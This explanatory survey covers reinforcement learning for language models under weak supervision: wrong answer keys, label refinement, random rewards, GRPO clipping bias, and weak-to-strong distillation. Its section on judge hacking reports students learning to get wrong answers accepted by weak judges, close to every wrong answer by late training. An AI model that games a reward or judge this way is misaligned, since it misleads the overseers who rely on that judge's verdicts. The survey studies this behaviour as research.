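The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive labels they used strings the model was unlikely to write, and for active ones they used wrong answers it had just given. They also tested a correction method, *online label refinement*, which replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer's share of the model's attempts is rising from one pass through the data to the next and it was the most common answer over the earlier passes. If the label is 15 but the model answers 25 in three of eight attempts, then four, then five, and so on, the method eventually changes the label to 25. It waits several passes before changing any labels, and waiting five worked best in most settings.

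The average scores (in %) on six mathematics tests, up from 24.8% before training, were:

| Wrong labels | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, refined | Active, GRPO | Active, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Active labels did more harm than inactive ones at every rate, and at 90% they left the student worse than before training. Refinement helped in all ten comparisons, by an average of 3.6 points with inactive labels and 3.9 with active ones. The individual figures are unsteady, however. With active labels, refinement gave a better result at 50% than at 30%, and the extra errors at 50% cannot explain that improvement.

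Refinement works because training on correctly labelled problems also improves the student's answers to the mislabelled ones. When half the labels were wrong and active, more than 90% of the answers it selected were right. Ordinary GRPO with those labels scored 35.5%, no better than ignoring the labels and rewarding the student's majority answer (36.9%). Refinement scored 41.9%. With 4,000 problems instead of 800, it still gained 3.6 points with active labels and 5.6 with inactive ones.

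A weak teacher's errors may be harder to correct than these. The active labels came from the student's current answers, so they could change during training, whereas a teacher that misreads a phrase may misread it in every problem that contains it. If the teacher's errors made a wrong answer steadily more common, refinement could even replace a correct label with that answer.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examined an answer key that was supposed to be entirely wrong. Earlier work had reported that a model could learn almost as much from such a key as from a correct one. Zhu and Kang rechecked its labels with GPT-5 Pro, a program and some manual inspection, and found that 16.4% were right or at least acceptable. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original checker had marked the right answer wrong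 because it was written in a different form.

After removing those labels, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0% lower on MATH, 10.0% lower on AIME and 8.5% lower on AMC than after training with correct labels, and no better than a model rewarded only for format. It also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts. All the wrong labels were the model's own earlier mistakes, so the model could easily match them, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels. Five variants of GRPO, including one designed for noisy rewards, failed to recover the lost accuracy when half the labels were wrong.

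Zhu and Kang's paper and the one by Plesner and colleagues largely agree about low error rates, though their titles suggest otherwise. With 10% of the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang found a loss of only 1.5%. The loss grew steadily as more labels were wrong, while reversing whole groups at random did little harm up to 30%.

Human errors can be as damaging. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection of questions to translate into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with between 32B and 685B parameters scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

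### Students that learn to convince the judge

A judge that sees no answer key has to decide whether a solution looks right. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with such judges. Each judge read the problem and the solution, and its confidence that the answer was correct became the reward. The results for the 1.5B student, which started at 61%, were:

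| Source of the reward | Accuracy after 150 steps | Wrong answers accepted, at the start | Wrong answers accepted, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 46.5% | 55% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43% | 56% | 98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44% | 54% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59% | 36% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 22% | 54% |
| Answer key | 65% | – | – |

The acceptance rates use a cutoff at which each judge initially accepted 80% of right answers (*t* = 0.80). At that cutoff, Qwen3-0.6B, the only judge smaller than its student, initially accepted 55% of wrong answers (*f* = 0.55). If those rates had stayed fixed, the student should have improved slowly. Instead, it gave more of the wrong answers that the judge accepted, until nearly all its wrong answers passed and its accuracy had fallen by about 15 points.

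Training with the judges brought the student no clear gain, even with the 7B judge, which was the best of them. Training with the answer key added 5.4 points on a larger set of 500 test problems. A 0.5B student gained little even from the answer key, so its results are weaker evidence about the judges. The conditions were hard on the judges, because they had to answer yes or no without working through the problem and training did not penalise the student for drifting from its starting point. The 0.6B judge was also hardly weaker than its student, solving 58.5% of the problems itself.

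The accepted errors were ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The student correctly found 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer.

Wang also describes work by Kenton and colleagues, who trained a model against a judge weaker than itself. The model learned to exploit the judge, and did so faster when the judge was even weaker. Huang and colleagues found that students exploited even accurate mathematics verifiers, especially ones fine-tuned for verification. Training can only reinforce answers that the student writes, so a flaw's danger also depends on how often it comes up. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) therefore estimates that danger from the number of rewarded answers that would trigger the flaw in each training step.

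Letting the judge reason before its verdict may help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies tasks without a checkable answer. Students trained by non-reasoning judges earned high rewards from those judges but scored poorly with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. Students trained by 4B and 8B reasoning judges improved with both their own judge and gpt-oss-120b. According to Wang, however, part of that success came from answers that also fooled gpt-oss-120b.

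### When checking is easier than solving

Weak judges could be useful because checking an answer can take less skill than finding it. A Countdown puzzle may take a long search to solve, but checking a solution takes only a few simple calculations. Formal proofs are a more extreme case, since a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof that it could never have found.

The advantage disappears when checking means doing the work again. To reject the answer about the pictures, a judge has to add 5, 8 and 28 itself. Plesner and colleagues did not try a model judge on GPQA because it would have had to solve the same multiple-choice questions as the student. Even with an answer key, a checker may still have to do some mathematics. In their example, 1/*e*² − 1/6 equals (6 − *e*²)/(6*e*²), but a program that compares the text would not accept one for the other.

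An informal proof has no short answer to check, and one unjustified step can invalidate pages of sound argument. A judge that could not have found the proof itself may miss that step, and training then rewards the student for a flawed proof.

How hard it is to check code depends on the verifier's tools. A computer can easily run a test, but Qwen3-4B had to predict the result by reading the program, and the student trained on its verdicts finished about 20 points behind the one trained with real tests. A weak model might therefore be more useful for writing tests that a computer then runs, though the tests could still be wrong or miss the cases in which the student's program fails.

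## When weak rewards teach reasoning and when the model memorises

A model can earn a high reward during training by finding better ways to solve problems or by memorising the answers to the training problems, so the reward alone does not show which it has done. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied which happens when supervision is poor, and why models differ.

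The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on mathematics, science and two types of algorithmic puzzle that they call graph tasks. Pretraining data contains a lot of mathematics, less science, and very few puzzles like these. They weakened the supervision by using as few as eight training problems, by using a partly wrong answer key, or by replacing the key with a reward based on the model's own outputs. Even without a key, the models had some outside help, because the researchers had used correct answers to choose problems that each model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts.

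### Training on eight problems

The model trained on only eight problems and wrote 64 answers to each at every step. Rahman and colleagues call the reward *saturated* at the first step where its average reaches 99% of the run's highest average. If that average is close to 1, nearly all the answers earn the same reward, and the model can learn little more from GRPO.

The table shows gains in percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems from MATH. The last column comes from separate runs on eight science problems.

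| Model | Saturation step | Gain by that step | Best further change | Gain after training on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 | 32.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 | 7.3 |

Llama earned nearly full reward after about 3,500 answers to each problem, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, needed about 19,300. On mathematics, the Qwen models did about as well with eight problems as with 2,048, but Llama needed at least 512 for a substantial gain. Rahman and colleagues conclude that a model whose reward rises over a long period has time to learn methods it can use elsewhere, while a model whose reward saturates quickly has mostly memorised.

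The contrast between the families fits this account, but the two Qwen models do not. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated earlier than its mathematical sibling and gained slightly more. (An appendix puts its gain at 42.6 points instead of 32.1, which would widen the difference.)

The models also started from different points. Llama had already been instruction-tuned, whereas the Qwen models were base models that may not have learned to present an answer. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 3.0% on MATH-500 and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct at 36.8%. Much of Qwen's gain may therefore have come from learning the answer format.

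The science runs support the same conclusion. Training on eight science problems raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's mathematics score as much as training on eight mathematics problems did. Rahman and colleagues think reasoning transferred between the subjects, but a habit of writing out steps and boxing the answer would transfer just as well.

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single-attempt accuracy rose by 29.7 points but its pass@16 rose by only 2.6, so it mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve. On the harder AIME 2024, however, its pass@16 rose by 16.7 points, or five problems out of 30.

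### When most of the answer key is wrong

In other runs, each model trained on a larger set of problems, usually 2,048, and the researchers replaced some of the gold answers with wrong ones. For each of these replacements, they sampled 96 answers from the model and used its most common wrong answer as the label. Yang, Zhu and colleagues would call these labels active, because the model already gives those answers.

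Most models did about as well with up to 30% of the labels wrong as with all of them correct. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% of the labels wrong. Llama declined on mathematics and science, and Qwen declined on the graph tasks, once half the labels were wrong.

The clearest sign of memorisation is Llama's training reward on mathematics, which rose in almost the same way whatever share of the labels was wrong. Llama therefore learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones. In the other settings, the reward was lower throughout training when more of the labels were wrong. When many labels are wrong, a reward that stays low can be a good sign, because a model that works problems out will often reach answers that don't match the labels.

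Qwen's tolerance for 70% wrong labels seems to contradict Zhu and Kang, who found steadily growing losses in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This is partly because the baselines differ. "Still improved" compares a model with itself before training, while Zhu and Kang compared it with a model trained on correct labels. A student can improve on its untrained self and still do worse than one trained on correct labels, as did the student that Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained on active labels.

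Rahman and colleagues report in an appendix that Qwen models still improved when almost all the labels were wrong, so Qwen's improvement with 30% of the labels right does not show that it learned from those correct labels. Some of the supposedly wrong labels may have been right by accident, as in the answer key that Zhu and Kang checked, but much of the gain probably did not depend on the labels at all.

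### Rewards from the model's own answers

A majority vote can replace the answer key in reinforcement learning, as it did in building preference pairs. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues proposed this in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025). The model answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. The researchers trained on each benchmark's own test questions, without the answers.

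Rahman and colleagues tried this reward on 1,024 separate training problems, using the majority of 16 answers as the label. They also tried *self-certainty*, which rewards a model for confidence in each next token. The score is the average distance between the model's next-token probabilities and a uniform distribution. A model can raise it by writing more predictable text, whether or not it is right.

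Self-certainty eventually ruined performance in every setting. Majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

By step 846, Qwen2.5-3B was answering 0 to every question. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water to get a given concentration, it correctly calculated 68.4 g, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a problem about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Because all its answers agreed, each earned full reward, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from.

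This collapse depends on taking a new vote during training. Shao and colleagues also used majority labels, but they took the vote before training, using 64 answers from the untrained model. A model that answers 0 to everything would earn almost no reward from these fixed labels. However, the labels cannot improve as the model does.

Even without a collapse, repeated voting can entrench popular wrong answers, as it can with preference pairs. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by checking answers with an outside tool. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tracks, without an answer key, how dominant the leading answer to each problem is and how often it changes.

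### Whether the steps support the answer

Rahman and colleagues tested whether Llama saturated quickly because it tried too few approaches. They had GPT-4o compare 16 solutions to each problem and group those that used the same strategy. Llama's solutions to the training problems were more diverse than Qwen's, although Llama learned less that carried over to new problems.

The diversity score has a weakness, however. It is

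diversity = (effective number of strategies − 1) ÷ (number of strategies − 1)

where the effective number is lower when a few strategies dominate. Sixteen solutions split evenly between two strategies score 1, the same as sixteen different strategies. If twelve solutions share one strategy and the other four each use their own, the score is only 0.37, despite there being five strategies. The score therefore measures how evenly a model spreads its attempts more than how many approaches it has, so it is a poor test of whether Llama tried enough of them.

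The researchers' other measure is *reasoning faithfulness*, or how well the written steps support the final answer. OpenAI's o3 gave each solution 1 if the steps led to the stated answer, 0.5 if they had serious gaps, and 0 if they did not support the answer. The score does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong answer that follows from a mistaken calculation can score 1. A solution that derives 68.4 g and then answers 0 should score 0.

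Faithfulness is likely to matter because rewarding an answer also reinforces the steps that produced it, and those steps may work on other problems. If the model has instead memorised the answer and written unrelated steps around it, the reward reinforces the memorised answer without teaching a method. On mathematics, the faithfulness measure separated the models as expected, with far fewer of Llama's correct answers supported by their steps.

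Faithfulness alone did not distinguish the models on the other tasks. On science, almost all correct solutions scored well, and on the graph tasks Llama and Qwen had similar scores. The researchers therefore measured diversity among faithful solutions only, and the model that learned best scored highest on this measure in all three domains. This result is suggestive, but each comparison involved only two or three models. The measurements also came from checkpoints during training on eight problems, so low faithfulness may partly result from memorising rather than cause it. Two other AI judges mostly agreed with o3, but the researchers compared them only on a small sample of solutions from one model.

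### Preparing Llama for weak rewards

To test cause and effect, Rahman and colleagues varied the training Llama3.2-3B received before reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of the base model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned the base model and this copy on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either long reasoning traces followed by solutions, or the solutions alone. They included Meta's instruction-tuned version for comparison. The table shows how much each version then gained from weak rewards.

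| Version of Llama3.2-3B | Eight problems | 70% wrong labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | None | None | None |
| Solutions only | None | None | None |
| Long traces | Modest | None | Modest |
| Extra mathematics, then solutions only | None | Modest | None |
| Extra mathematics, then long traces | Largest | Largest | Largest |

Long traces made the most difference, and the extra mathematics increased their effect. The "solutions only" data contained more than final answers. In the paper's example, the solution still has five numbered steps but lacks the exploratory reasoning before it. This fits Li and colleagues' result with traces stripped of their reasoning.

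Long traces also raised Llama's faithfulness and delayed saturation, as the researchers had predicted. But they also changed much else, including the length of Llama's answers and probably how often it checked its work. To isolate the effect of faithfulness, the researchers would need equally long traces whose steps did not support the answers.

The experiment shows that the difference between Llama and Qwen is not fixed by their architecture, since suitable training gave Llama much of what it lacked. But all 43,500 traces used in that training ended in correct answers, so the weak reward worked only after a large amount of reliable supervision.

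### Random rewards and Qwen's habit of writing Python

Some Qwen models need no useful reward at all. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under five different rewards. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and gained the following:

| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer of the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
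| Chance (each answer had a 50% probability of reward) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rad and colleagues' reasoning implies that a random reward should teach nothing, because it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and that the reward for wrong answers should do harm. Rewarding wrong answers may have helped because many of the wrong labels were close to the right answer, or because an answer had to be readable to match a label. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse.

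Shao and colleagues first looked for an ability that training might bring out. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. When asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, predicted the output as 10.816653826391969, and correctly answered 3√13. Its solutions were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 35.0% without. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of its solutions contained code.

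Prompting had a similar effect. Making each solution begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. This is strong evidence for elicitation, but code doesn't explain all of the gains. When the researchers withheld the reward from any solution that contained Python, the gain from rewarding boxed answers disappeared, but the MATH-500 gain from rewarding wrong answers remained.

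### Test questions the model had seen before

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised problems from the MATH-500 test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the rate was 0% for both models.

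To rule out memory, Wu and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic expressions they had generated, each with five or ten operations. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed performance. Results on AIME also fit their account. In Shao and colleagues' runs, random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 exam. On the 2025 exam, which is newer than the models, rewards other than correct answers changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

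However, long arithmetic is a narrow test because it offers little choice of strategy, so a reward that works by making a good strategy more common would have little effect. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen often still solved familiar problems correctly after they changed the numbers, which it could not do by recalling the old answers. It may have memorised the types of problem and ways to solve them.

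*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorised answers inside the model and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. For these tests, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which comes close to assuming the explanation it is testing.

### A starting score that was too low

Some of the gain may only reflect poor testing of the untrained model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of them reported scores for the untrained models that were well below the official figures or those from standard evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than its starting model did under a proper test.

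Wu and colleagues found that much of what looked like learning was adaptation to the official chat template, a fixed layout around the question. The template sharply lowered the base Qwen models' scores, and training with spurious rewards mostly brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, reports a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 from a prompt unrelated to the task. If that figure is in percentage points, as in their earlier paper, it nearly matches the gain from random rewards.

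This matters for the experiments with small reasoning models as teachers, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B was one of the students. Yuan and colleagues measured its score on MATH before training at 60.2%, almost 11 points above the score reported in *Spurious Rewards*. Their gain of 19 points is therefore harder to attribute to a bad prompt.

### A bias in GRPO

Poor prompts explain why there was so much room for improvement, but not how random rewards could produce it. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to *clipping*, which limits how far GRPO can change a token's probability in one update, typically to 20% in either direction. With random rewards, increases and decreases should cancel out. But once a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, clipping blocks further increases and still allows decreases. Below the lower limit, it blocks further decreases and still allows increases.

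In Wu and colleagues' example, a token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and both pull it back towards the middle. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect and the net push is upwards. Tokens that were already likely become more likely, which strengthens the model's existing habits, such as writing Python.

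Some evidence from outside language models supports this. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on a choice between two equally good options and found that it drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, did not. In Shao and colleagues' own experiments, random rewards gave no robust gain without clipping, although a few runs did well by chance.

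Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved when they turned it off. They also calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The runs without clipping are stronger evidence against the theory than this calculation, because the ordinary signal from random rewards averages out over many updates, while even a small bias can accumulate.

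Chen and colleagues argue instead that random rewards help models that are already strong on the task. A version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 after 100 steps of training without clipping, but training broke down at around step 150. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed no comparable gain. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that contamination cannot explain the improvements, but they also say that the Llama model's teacher and the base model it was built from both show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

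Their mathematics does not explain the gains either. If *n* of the *G* answers in a group are right, they show that random rewards cost the right answers, on average,

*n*(*G* − *n*) ÷ *G*

of the push that correct rewards would have given them. In a group of 16, this is 3 when 12 answers are right and 4 when 8 are right, which may help to explain why stronger models train more steadily. But it is also 3 when only 4 are right. In every case the loss equals the whole push from correct rewards, so on average random rewards do not favour right answers at all.

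In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues make clipping the main explanation and warn that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect "genuine capability improvements". *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) still called the question open because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### How much of a gain the reward explains

These explanations can all be true at once. A prompt can keep a model from showing an ability it has, that ability can include memories of the test, and the training algorithm can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. None of these explanations requires the reward to contain information about which answers are right.

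The training prompts matter too. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math when it trains on mathematics. When the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, it improves little on MATH and gets worse on AMC. The reward is equally uninformative in both cases, but only the mathematics prompts exercise the habits that the test requires. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute conflicting reinforcement learning results to how well a model already suits the task.

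A run with random rewards is therefore a useful control. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 with correct rewards, but this was only 7.7 points more than it gained with random ones. The 7.7 points are a better estimate of how much the model learned from the correct answers. By the same comparison, only about half the peak gain from Plesner and colleagues' 4B judge is evidence that its verdicts helped.

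## Passing on only what a small model gained from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning takes less compute on a small model than on a large one. But fine-tuning the large model on the small one's written traces passes on the small model's mistakes and habits along with what it learned. Several methods from 2026 instead pass on only the policy shift, which is the change that reinforcement learning made to the small model's token probabilities.

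### Why copying a weaker teacher can lower a student's score

On-policy distillation moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's on text that the student has written. The usual measure of the distance between the two models is the reverse KL divergence,

distance = Σ *p*(student) × log [*p*(student) ÷ *p*(teacher)]

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. It is zero only when the two models' probabilities are identical.

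The student gets guidance on every token instead of one verdict per answer, and the method needs no answer key. But if training reduces the distance between student and teacher to zero, the student becomes a copy of its teacher. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one right and one wrong, and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.40 while the teacher gives it 0.30. Training then lowers the student's probability to 0.30.

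In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) saw such a decline with real models. The teacher, JustRL-1.5B, scored 51.3% on AIME 2024, and the student, R1-Distill-7B, scored 56.7%. After plain on-policy distillation, the student's score fell to about 50%.

Copying does help a student that starts with lower scores than its teacher, even if the teacher is smaller. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, plain distillation from a 4B teacher raised an 8B student's average on four sets of competition problems from 17.0% to 46.5%. The teacher averaged 48.8%, so the student was larger but started out weaker.

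### The policy shift

For each token, the policy shift is

shift = log *p*(after reinforcement learning) − log *p*(before)

Suppose that reinforcement learning raises the right token from 0.10 to 0.30 in the teacher, and that the student starts at 0.40. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities, so applying the shift means multiplying each of the student's probabilities by the teacher's ratio of after to before:

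| | Right token | Wrong token |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher before | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Teacher after | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| After ÷ before | 3.00 | 0.78 |
| Student at the start | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Student × ratio | 1.20 | 0.47 |
| Renormalised to sum to 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Copying the teacher gives 0.30, while applying the change that training made to the teacher gives 0.72. The trained teacher still gives the wrong token a higher probability than the right one, but training raised the right token's probability.

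The shift can also be stronger or weaker. With a strength *s*, the student's target is proportional to

*p*(student at the start) × [*p*(after) ÷ *p*(before)]^*s*

In the example, the right token ends at 0.57 with *s* = 0.5 and at 0.91 with *s* = 2.

There is a theoretical reason to expect the shift to be useful. Suppose reinforcement learning maximises the reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. The best possible result gives each answer the probability

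*p*(after) = *p*(before) × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms, the shift equals the reward divided by β, minus a constant that is the same for every answer to a question. Two checkpoints of the small model would then contain the reward it trained on, and a larger model could learn from that reward without an answer key.

Real teachers fit this theory only loosely. No training run reaches the exact optimum, and Feng and colleagues set β to zero when they trained their own teachers. The 4B teacher above was also trained with β at zero. The formula also describes whole answers, whereas the methods apply the shift one token at a time.

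Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, had already used this kind of reward to train a student to outperform its teacher. They showed that plain on-policy distillation is equivalent to reinforcement learning whose reward is the log ratio of the teacher to some reference model, with an equally weighted penalty for moving away from that reference. They then raised the reward's weight to 1.25. If the student is an earlier version of the teacher, at 0.10 in the example, the higher weight raises the target from 0.30 to 0.38.

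They tested this on Qwen3-4B, using a copy of the same model that had been through reinforcement learning as the teacher. The teacher averaged 46.0% on four mathematics tests. The student averaged 46.5% with plain distillation and 48.0% with the heavier reward. Training the teacher for another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised its average to only 46.9%. A reward weight of 1.5 could make the student's training unstable.

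Yang, Liu and colleagues also proposed using the teacher's checkpoint from before its training run as the reference when the two models differ in size, but they tried this only with a student smaller than its teacher. Their formula uses the same reference model for both the reward and the penalty. The weak-to-strong methods instead measure the shift used as the reward against the teacher's starting point, and the penalty against the student's.

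### The shift as a reward

Direct-OPD, the method of Feng and colleagues, trains the student to maximise

average shift of its answers − α × divergence from its own starting point

The ideal solution is the target given above, with *s* = 1/α. The student writes four answers to each problem, each up to 2,048 tokens long, and the two small models score the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. Each token's reward is its own shift, regardless of how it affects the rest of the answer.

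The main teacher pair was R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, and JustRL-1.5B, the same model after reinforcement learning. The scores (in %) average 32 answers to each problem:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher before reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 24.0 |
| Teacher after reinforcement learning | 51.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before and after Direct-OPD | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
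| R1-Distill-7B, before and after Direct-OPD | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, before and after Direct-OPD | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

Qwen3-4B started 21 points above its teacher on AIME 2024 and still gained five. R1-Distill-7B finished about 12 points above its teacher and 13 above the result of plain distillation.

A second pair gave similar gains with a much better teacher. Reinforcement learning had raised QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B from 61.8% to 72.5% on AIME 2024, and transferring that change raised Qwen3-1.7B to 59.0% and R1-Distill-7B to 61.2%. This fits the idea that a student receives the teacher's change and not its level of skill. The drawback is that both students still scored well below the teacher. Plain distillation might have worked better, but Feng and colleagues give no score for it with this pair.

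They also compared Direct-OPD with reinforcement learning applied directly to R1-Distill-7B. They trained the 1.5B model for up to 1,500 steps, saved it at five points, and transferred the shift from each. Shifts saved at step 600 or later gave better AIME 2025 scores than direct training reached in a similar time. The shift from step 300 was weaker, which is some evidence that the student's improvement depends on the content of the shift and not just on more training. A control with an uninformative shift would have tested this better, especially since some Qwen models improve with random rewards.

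The full 1,500 steps took about 160 hours for the 1.5B model and 320 hours for the 7B model, each on 32 Nvidia A100 processors. The transfer took another 4 hours on 8 processors. Using the small teacher therefore took about 5,150 processor-hours in total, half the 10,240 needed to train the 7B model directly. If a suitable teacher pair already exists, the transfer alone takes 32 processor-hours.

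The shift becomes less reliable as an answer gets longer. After 40 steps of training with a 2,048-token limit, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8% on the two exams, compared with 45.6% when the limit was about 6,000. Feng and colleagues suggest that later parts of a long answer are unfamiliar to the small models. A token can have a large shift even when both small models give it a very low probability. If its probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the shift is 2.3, twice that of the right token in the worked example.

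For the same reason, a higher average shift did not always mean better accuracy. If α is too low, the student can drift into text where the small models' ratio is mostly noise, and if α is too high, the student can hardly change. The best value varied between pairs of models, so the researchers raised or lowered α by 1% per step depending on whether the average shift was positive or negative.

### A teacher assembled from three models

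*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* has almost the same target but turns it into a teacher that the student can copy. The method works with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

new teacher = student's starting logits + *s* × (better small model's logits − worse small model's logits)

In the two-token example with *s* = 1, this "proxy teacher" gives the right token a probability of 0.72. The student then learns from it by plain on-policy distillation. The starting logits come from a frozen copy of the student, so the target stays fixed as the student improves.

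The student was Qwen3-8B with its long "thinking" mode switched off. The small models were Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning, with separate runs for mathematics and programming. The average scores (in %) were:

| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 4B teacher before reinforcement learning | 14.9 | 54.8 |
| 4B teacher after reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| 8B student, untrained | 17.0 | 57.6 |
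| 8B student, plain distillation | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| 8B student, proxy teacher | 51.8 | 60.9 |

The proxy teacher beat plain distillation by 5.3 points in mathematics and 2.2 in programming. The student outscored its 4B teacher by three points in mathematics but scored slightly below it in programming. The results do not include reinforcement learning applied directly to the 8B student, so they do not show whether the small teacher was a good substitute for it.

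Each training step took 1,043 seconds on two Nvidia B200 processors, compared with 868 for plain distillation, or about 58 processor-hours instead of 48 over the full 100 steps. These figures exclude the teacher's own training, which took 500 steps for mathematics and 300 for programming.

Plain distillation slightly reduced the student's instruction following, but training with the proxy teacher did not. After training with the proxy teacher on mathematics alone, the student scored 27.0% on IFBench, up from 26.3%, and 56.5% on GPQA-Diamond, about two points more than with plain distillation.

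The two small models can be different models rather than one model at two stages of training. In another experiment, the researchers subtracted the logits of Qwen3-0.6B from those of the original Qwen3-4B. These models averaged 1.7% and 14.9% in mathematics. The student rose from 17.0% to 23.0%, and it gained 1.2 points in programming. This is a stricter weak-to-strong test than the main experiment because both small models scored below the student. However, nearly half of the mathematics gain came from one of the four tests, where the score rose from 9.0% to 20.1%. Without a self-training control, it is also hard to tell how much the student learned from the small models.

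A third version gave one copy of Qwen3-4B a correct hint and the other a wrong hint, then used the difference between the two copies. It added 1.4 points in mathematics and 1.1 in programming.

### Amplifying the student's own updates

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* keeps reinforcement learning on the student and uses the teacher's shift to speed it up. GRPO calculates how each token's logits should change to earn more reward. Reverse distillation splits that update into a part along the direction of the teacher's shift and a part at right angles to it, then enlarges the first part:

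new update = update + λ × (part of the update along the shift)

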